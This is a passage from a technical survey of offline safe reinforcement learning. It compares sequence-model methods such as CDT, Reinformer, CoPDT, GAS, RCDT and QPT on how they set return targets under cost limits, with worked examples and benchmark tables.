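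| Navigator | Reached the goal | Close-encounter rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 100% | 30% |
| BCRL | 88% | 26% |
| CAPS | 73% | 23% |
| LSPC | 23% | 17% |
| CCAC | 0% | 11% |

BCRL reached the goal most often of the four and stayed closest to the captains' routes, but it had the most close encounters. It improved on the captains by only 4 percentage points, with a reported spread of 3. The other vessels could not react to the agent, so the simulated risk of an encounter may be too high or too low.

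## Learned return targets for sequence and generative policies, 2024 to 2026

CDT requires the user to specify a cost limit and a target return. The application usually determines the limit, but the best target return is close to J*(κ), which the user does not know. The policy earns less reward than it could if the target is too low, and a target that is too high may conflict with the cost limit.

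When the requested return conflicted with the cost limit, CDT's relabelling made the policy favour the limit on the five tasks its developers tested, but it does not always do so. Xue, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, requested four different returns and four different costs from CDT in PointButton1, a navigation task. The actual reward and cost both changed with the requested return, but the actual cost hardly changed with the requested cost. The methods below try to learn a high return target that is compatible with the limit, or to make the policy depend less on the target.

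### Predicting the largest return-to-go

The first step came from work without safety costs. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trains a transformer to predict a return-to-go before it predicts an action. The predicted return-to-go is an upper expectile of the recorded returns-to-go. As the expectile level m approaches 1, the prediction approaches the largest return-to-go recorded after the same recent history. At each step, the agent observes the state, predicts a new target this way and chooses an action that fits it. It never subtracts rewards from an initial target, so the target can rise during an episode.

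Zhuang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small maze. The goal gives a reward of 1, a bomb gives −1 and every other place gives 0. One recorded trajectory goes from the start through a junction to a dead end, for a return of 0. The other begins elsewhere, passes through the same junction and reaches the goal. If a Decision Transformer is placed at the first trajectory's start and asked for a return of 0, it reaches the junction and continues to the dead end, because the requested return is still 0. If it is asked for 1, that combination of start and return never occurs in the data, and it may walk into the bomb. Reinformer should predict 0 at the start and 1 at the junction, then follow the second trajectory to the goal.

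Reinformer still underestimates the best return from the start. The agent can earn 1 from there, but Reinformer predicts 0 because no single recorded trajectory connects the start to the goal. This can also lead to a bad choice if a third trajectory leaves the start by another route and earns 0.5. Reinformer then predicts 0.5 and takes that route, so it never reaches the junction. A method that uses Bellman backups would pass the value of 1 back from the junction to the start.

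Stitching is also difficult at the junction because the model predicts from the last K steps, not only from the current state. An agent that has just followed the first trajectory has a history that matches only that trajectory, so a model that fits the data perfectly would again predict 0. Stitching in this example therefore needs either a very short history or a network that generalises across histories.

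Zhuang and colleagues report that Reinformer is competitive with value-based methods on D4RL and outperforms other sequence models, particularly where stitching matters. But it cannot account for a cost limit. In the slow/fast problem, its prediction approaches 10 as m approaches 1, so it always chooses fast.

### Predicting return from the remaining cost

Xue and colleagues' method, CoPDT (2025), makes the return target depend on the cost the agent may still incur. A network predicts a normal distribution over returns-to-go from the current state and cost-to-go. The network learns by maximum likelihood from recorded data. During an episode, the agent draws candidate returns from this distribution and uses a high quantile of them as its target. The policy, a transformer like CDT's, then predicts an action for that target and the remaining cost.

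The quantile level falls as the agent uses up its budget:

β = β_end + (β_start − β_end) · (remaining cost / initial limit).

Xue and colleagues usually fix β_start at 0.99 and adjust only β_end. Lowering β_end makes the agent more cautious without retraining. Their printed formula caps β at β_end, which would keep β constant whenever β_end is smaller than β_start. But they explain that a larger remaining budget should permit a bolder target, which fits a formula where β_end is the minimum value of β.

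The argument for a high quantile uses Bayes' theorem. At a given cost, the probability of a return, given that the rest of the trajectory is expert, is proportional to the probability of that return times the probability that a trajectory with that return and cost is expert. The first factor rules out returns that rarely occur, and the second favours large returns. The high quantile is a practical compromise between the two.

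CoPDT conditions its return prediction on the exact cost-to-go, whereas a cost limit also allows trajectories with lower costs. In the five-trajectory example used earlier to explain CDT, a cost-to-go of 10 corresponds to trajectory C, which has a return of 45. Trajectory B also satisfies a limit of 10, with a return of 50 and a cost of 6. The prediction therefore follows the reward frontier RF, the best return at exactly a given cost, and can miss a safer trajectory with a higher return.

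The normal distribution can also produce targets that never occurred. If half the episodes in a slow/fast dataset are fast, two thirds of the zero-cost episodes have a return of 4 and one third have a return of 10. A normal distribution fitted to these returns has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.8, so its 0.99 quantile is about 12.6, which is higher than any return observed. Choosing a low quantile to be cautious does not help much, because the distribution reflects luck as well as skill, and every zero-cost fast episode was lucky.

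CoPDT's tests covered 26 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with cost limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80. The table gives averages over all of them, and the number of tasks on which the cost, averaged over the four limits, was within the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPDT | 0.40 | 1.11 | 16 |
| CDT | 0.56 | 2.19 | 7 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 1.37 | 16 |
| LSPC | 0.42 | 1.88 | 14 |

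Learning the return target made the sequence model considerably safer, and CoPDT satisfied the cost limit on more than twice as many tasks as CDT. However, it still exceeded the limit on average and earned less reward. On one of the car's circling tasks, its cost was 3.34 times the limit.

### Goal functions in GAS

Liu and colleagues' 2026 method, Goal-Assisted Stitching (GAS), learns separate targets for reward and cost. The user still requests a return R̂ and a cost limit Ĉ. Two networks, called goal functions, turn this request into a reward goal V_R and a cost goal V_C for the current state, and the policy receives these goals along with the original request. All the networks are feedforward and lack a transformer's memory. On a task in which a car drives in circles, CDT performed about equally well with a history of 1 step or 10, and Liu and colleagues concluded that a long history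 adds little and hinders stitching.

Training begins by cutting trajectories into segments. For a state at step t, GAS does not record only the reward and cost to the end of the episode. It also records the sums up to every later step Γ:

R = r_t + … + r_Γ and C = c_t + … + c_Γ.

A trajectory may do well for 20 steps after reaching a state and then fail. Its return-to-go from that state is poor, but the 20-step segment is a useful example for an agent that reaches the same state with 20 steps left. The goal functions therefore also take the time remaining as an input. If the last step of an episode is T, a segment from t to Γ counts as an example for step t′ = t + T − Γ, where the time remaining equals the segment's length.

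Next, GAS replaces the recorded return and cost with artificial requests, because users will rarely ask for exactly what a trajectory achieved. For each segment it draws

R̂ uniformly between (1 − δ)R and (1 + δ)R

Ĉ uniformly between C and C_max,

where δ is 0.1 in the main experiments and C_max is the highest cost return in the data. CDT attaches artificial requests to whole trajectories and trains the policy to imitate them directly. GAS attaches them to individual steps and uses them first to train the goal functions.

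The reward goal then minimises the expectile loss

E[|α − 1(A_R < 0)| · A_R²], with A_R = 1(V_C < Ĉ) · R − V_R,

and the cost goal minimises

E[|α − 1(A_R < 0)| · (C − V_C)²].

The weights in the second loss come from the reward error A_R, so segments with high returns also count more towards the cost goal. C2IQL uses the same idea, with reward and cost belonging to one implicit policy. The expectile level α is 0.8.

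Finally, the policy imitates the recorded actions with the weight

1(V_C < Ĉ) · |α − 1(A_R < 0)|.

Liu and colleagues call this constrained advantage-weighted regression. Its weights have only two positive values, unlike the exponential weights described earlier. With α = 0.8, an action counts four times as much if its segment earned at least the reward goal. The loss is a squared error, so the policy outputs a single weighted average of the recorded actions and cannot randomise between them.

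Most recorded steps have low remaining rewards and costs, so half of the time GAS samples only from the top 10% of returns at each level of cost. On a drone circling task, results were similar for any top share up to 40% and became sensitive to it only when it was much larger.

### What the reward goal converges to

The GAS paper claims that as α approaches 1, the reward goal converges to the largest recorded return that satisfies the cost limit. The proof uses the standard limit of an expectile, which is correct, but the claim depends on which segments the regression compares.

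The indicator 1(V_C < Ĉ) cannot select the safe segments because it tests the predicted cost goal rather than the segment's own cost C. The predicted goal depends on the state, the request and the time remaining, so for a given input the indicator is the same for every segment, whatever its cost.

GAS filters out segments that exceed the cost limit when it generates the artificial requests. It draws Ĉ from the range above each segment's cost, so a segment with a cost of 14 never appears as an example for a limit of 10. Every segment used in the regression at Ĉ therefore has a cost of at most Ĉ. A correctly fitted V_C is a weighted average of those costs, so it cannot exceed Ĉ, and the indicator is 1 unless all the costs equal Ĉ. The indicator matters mainly when the network overestimates V_C. It then sets the reward target to 0 for every segment at that input and removes them all from the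 policy's training, including the safe ones.

The artificial returns impose a second filter, which the convergence claim leaves out. A segment with return R appears only with requests within 10% of R. For a request R̂, the regression therefore sees only segments with returns between R̂/1.1 and R̂/0.9, and the reward goal cannot rise above about 1.11 times the request. The five trajectories from the CDT example show the consequence at a cost limit of 10, where the best safe return is 50:

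| Requested return | Trajectories the regression sees | Reward goal as α approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A (30) | 30 |
| 46 | B (50), C (45) | 50 |
| 50 | B (50) | 50 |
| 70 | none | not determined by the data |

A user who requests a return of 30 gets a goal of 30, even though the data contain a safe trajectory that earned 50. If the user requests 70, the network has to extrapolate. The goal function can correct a request that is slightly off, but with an exact fit it does not find the maximum from an arbitrary request. A real network shares information between neighbouring requests, which may widen the range of requests it can correct.

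GAS's published settings fit this reading. Liu and colleagues chose a separate return to request for every task and limit. On one of the car's circling tasks, the requested return rises from 4 at the strictest limit to 18 at the loosest. They say that GAS is not sensitive to these numbers, which they tested at a limit of 20% of the maximum cost. GAS stayed within the limit as the requested return rose, whereas a version without artificial requests was safe only for a narrow range of requested returns. This is good evidence that an excessive request does not make GAS unsafe, but it is not evidence that the reward goal equals the best achievable return.

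Even with segments, GAS needs a good recorded trajectory at the start. At the first step the whole episode remains, and only complete trajectories are that long. With an exact fit, the largest possible reward goal at that step is therefore the best return of any recorded trajectory within the limit, which is the dataset frontier PF(κ). More segments become available as the episode continues, so GAS can switch to a better continuation later, as Reinformer does at the junction. But it never adds the values of different segments together. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GAS selects good segments from safe data and does not build new safe trajectories by combining safe and unsafe data.

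Lucky episodes cause the same problem for GAS as for CDT. In the half-fast dataset, a request for a reward of 10 with a cost limit of 0.5 matches only the fast episodes that happened to incur no cost, so the reward goal is 10, the cost goal is 0 and the policy always chooses fast. No episode matches a request for 7, the true optimum. Sampling the top 10% of returns at each cost makes the problem worse, because the top zero-cost episodes are all lucky.

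### How GAS performs

Liu and colleagues tested GAS at tight limits of 10%, 20% and 30% of each task's maximum cost, and at loose limits of 70%, 80% and 90%. The table gives averages over eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with costs as multiples of the limit.

| Method | Reward, tight limits | Cost, tight limits | Reward, loose limits | Cost, loose limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
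| CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CCAC | 0.55 | 1.31 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

At tight limits, GAS and CDT earn almost the same reward, but CDT exceeds the limit on five of the eight tasks and GAS on none. At loose limits, both are safe on average and GAS earns more, partly because it uses more of the permitted cost. The largest difference in reward is on the drone's running task, where GAS earns 0.89 at a cost of 0.92 and CDT earns 0.70 at a cost of 0.48. Each of these costs is an average over three limits, which can hide a violation at the strictest one.

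GAS also stayed within the tight limits on four circling tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and on five tasks with a speed limit. The paper's results do not support its description of GAS as the best safe method on every task at tight limits. On the ball's circling task, for example, CCAC earned a reward of 0.77 at a cost of 0.35, while GAS earned 0.71 at a cost of 0.84. On the car's second circling task in Safety-Gymnasium, FISOR and CAPS were both safe and earned more than GAS.

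The comparison with CDT also depends on the target returns CDT was given, and different targets might have made CDT safer at tight limits. On the car's circling task, GAS trained in 8 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 11 and a half hours for CDT. CPQ took just over 2 hours, but it needs a separate run for every limit.

Liu and colleagues also varied the expectile level, α. At 0.5, which gives every segment the same weight, GAS performed much like CDT. Levels from 0.6 to 0.9 worked well, but at 0.99 GAS exceeded the limit on the drone's running task. They attribute this to lucky transitions, which an extreme expectile favours. That is plausible, but α also sets the policy's weights, and at 0.99 an action above the reward goal counts 99 times as much as one below it. The policy then depends on a few examples, which could be unsafe even in a deterministic simulator. The experiment doesn't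 separate the two effects. Removing the segments lowered performance almost everywhere and led to violations at tight limits, so the segments do more than add training data.

### Treating the limit as a boundary

A user who sets a cost limit of 10 wants as much reward as possible within that limit, and does not need the cost to be exactly 10. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary training of a sequence model obscures this difference between reward and cost, because it teaches the model to match both the requested reward and the requested cost.

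The 2025 paper on Boundary-to-Region supervision addresses the asymmetry by treating the cost limit as a boundary that the policy must stay inside, not as a target. Trajectory B, with a cost of 6, then becomes a valid example for a limit of 10. The random cost limits in GAS have the same effect because they pair each segment with any limit above its cost. CoPDT's prediction of return from cost does not have this effect.

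To work out when a requested return and cost are realistic, Bai and colleagues also extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in return to cover both requests. Up to a constant, the bound keeps the form q · (1/α + 2) · H², where q is the probability that a step departs from its usual outcome and H is the number of steps in an episode, but α is now the probability that the behaviour policy achieves both the requested return and the requested cost. Requesting a high return at a low cost is therefore risky, because the combination may be rare in the data even if each number is common. If one trajectory in 1,000 achieves both, q = 0.001 and H = 200, the expression is about 40,000, far above the 200 that an agent with rewards of at most 1 could earn.

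The theorem has a matching inequality for cost, but it only limits how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost. A safety guarantee needs a limit on how far the actual cost can exceed it. Because costs are bounded, a similar argument probably gives that limit, but the theorem does not state it.

### A cost penalty during training

Bai and colleagues' own method, RCDT, leaves the choice of request to the user and trains the policy so that a bad request does less damage. It keeps CDT's inputs and adds three things to the imitation loss.

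First, each trajectory τ has a weight in the loss that depends on its total return and cost:

W(τ) = exp(aR(τ)) · sigmoid(b(c_lim − C(τ))).

The sigmoid function is close to 1 for costs well below the reference c_lim and close to 0 for costs well above it. The constants a and b weight return and cost. Second, a reward critic adds a bonus for actions with a high estimated value. Third, a cost critic adds a penalty λ times the estimated future cost. RCDT adjusts λ as a Lagrangian method does, by comparing the policy's estimated cost with a reference level κ.

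Here κ is only a training setting. The user can request other limits afterwards, which avoids training one policy per limit. Bai and colleagues describe λ as a regularisation coefficient, not as the exact multiplier of a constraint. The same λ applies to every limit, whereas CCAC gives each limit its own multiplier.

The average cost that controls λ can also equal κ when the policy exceeds some of the requested limits. Suppose κ is 20 and the training examples are split equally between requested costs of 10 and 30. If the policy incurs a cost of 18 on the first request and 22 on the second, the average is 20 and λ stops changing, although the policy exceeds the first limit by 80%. The policy has to distinguish the two requests through its cost-to-go input, as in CDT.

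The trajectory weights also favour lucky episodes, because they use the recorded totals. In the slow/fast problem, a fast episode with zero cost has the largest weight. The cost critic can counteract this if it is accurate, because it then estimates an expected cost of 1 for fast. The critic gives RCDT information about average costs that CDT, CoPDT and GAS lack. Bai and colleagues evaluated one trained policy at several cost limits on DSRL and report a better balance of reward and cost than earlier methods.

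### Choosing among candidate targets

Learned values can also replace the user's choice of target when the agent acts. Wang and Zhou's CQDT (2025) uses value-based learning to improve CDT. Liu and colleagues object that it trains many policies, one constraint at a time, which they call extremely inefficient.

QPT, a 2026 method by Hu and colleagues, trains a single policy. Its loss is the squared imitation error, minus a multiple of the estimated reward value Q of the policy's actions, plus a multiple of their estimated cost Q_c. At each step of an episode, the agent generates an action for each of several pairs of requested return and cost. It discards any action whose Q_c is not below the cost requested in its pair, then executes the remaining action with the highest Q.

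This means the user does not have to find the one right request, because a bad candidate does no harm if the critics recognise the resulting action as bad. But the decision then depends on the critics' accuracy. Hu and colleagues warn that more candidates give the agent not only more options but also more chances to select an action whose value is estimated wrongly. As in SaFormer and CAPS, the test applies to one action at a time, so with exact values and a limit of 0.5, QPT would always choose slow.

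QPT trains two networks for each value and uses the lower of their estimates as the training target. This helps avoid overestimating reward, but it works against safety in the cost critic because it can lead it to underestimate cost. If two unbiased estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one is about 0.56 too low on average. Using the higher estimate would be the cautious choice for cost.

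Despite this, QPT stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 38 DSRL tasks. The table compares its average rewards with those of three other methods, with average costs in brackets as multiples of the limit.

| Suite | QPT | CDT | CAPS | Imitation of safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.42 (0.69) | 0.51 (2.73) | 0.28 (1.27) | 0.36 (0.74) |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.61 (0.95) | 0.51 (0.72) | 0.58 (0.44) |
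| MetaDrive (9) | 0.71 (0.84) | 0.42 (0.57) | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.36 (0.13) |

QPT improved on CDT most in the driving tasks, where it earned far more reward and stayed within the cost limit. In Safety-Gymnasium, QPT earned less reward than CDT, but CDT's cost was nearly three times the limit.

The perfect safety record calls for some caution because Hu and colleagues reported the highest-reward configuration among those that were safe in evaluation. QPT's cost stayed within the limit on all 38 tasks, but on 13 of them it was between 0.90 and 0.99 of the limit. Selecting configurations by their measured cost tends to produce this pattern.

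Further tests on a hopping robot with a speed limit show how the parts of QPT contribute.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence model | 0.04 | 1.49 |
| With CDT's relabelling | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| With relabelling and choice among candidates | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| With relabelling and critics in training | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| All of these | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Choosing among candidate targets raised the reward by 0.19 when the critics had also been used to train the policy, but by only 0.02 when they had not. A policy trained only to imitate may generate similar actions for every candidate, so that choosing among them makes little difference. Using only the reward critic gave a reward of 0.85 but raised the cost to 0.99, while using only the cost critic lowered the cost to 0.22 and the reward to 0.15.

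### Tuning targets after deployment

All these methods set their targets from recorded data, so an error in the data or in a critic goes unnoticed until the agent acts. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi and colleagues (2025), instead keeps the trained policy fixed and tunes its targets after deployment, with guarantees for the tuning. Measuring what a request achieves corrects for luck, which relabelling cannot do. In the slow/fast problem, live episodes would show that requesting a return of 10 at a cost of 0 leads to an expected cost of 1.

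But tuning can only find the best behaviour the policy can already produce. The requests the slow/fast data support lead to "always slow" or "always fast", so the best safe request earns 4. To reach 7, the agent would also have to randomise between two requests at the start of each episode. The method also needs trial episodes with real consequences.

### Several constraints

Additional cost limits make a realistic request harder to find. Bai and colleagues note that their analysis extends to any number of requested totals, and that the bound still depends on how often trajectories in the data achieve all of them together. If one trajectory in ten achieves a given return, one in ten a given cost and one in ten a second cost, and these outcomes are independent, only one in 1,000 achieves all three. CORMA is a method for problems with several constraints.

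CoPDT uses one policy for all 26 tasks, each with its own cost function, and identifies the current task from an expert trajectory. An encoder processes steps that incur a cost separately from those that don't, then averages the results into a description of the task. This matters because costs are rare, and a short excerpt may contain none.

With four cost limits per task, CoPDT's single policy had an average reward of 0.38 and an average cost of 1.45. A version of CDT given short excerpts of expert trajectories had a higher reward, 0.58, but also a higher cost, 4.38. On speed limits unseen in training, CoPDT did better than that version of CDT but worse than policies trained on data for those limits. Training the pretrained policy further on ten expert trajectories for a new speed limit gave better results than training on those ten alone.
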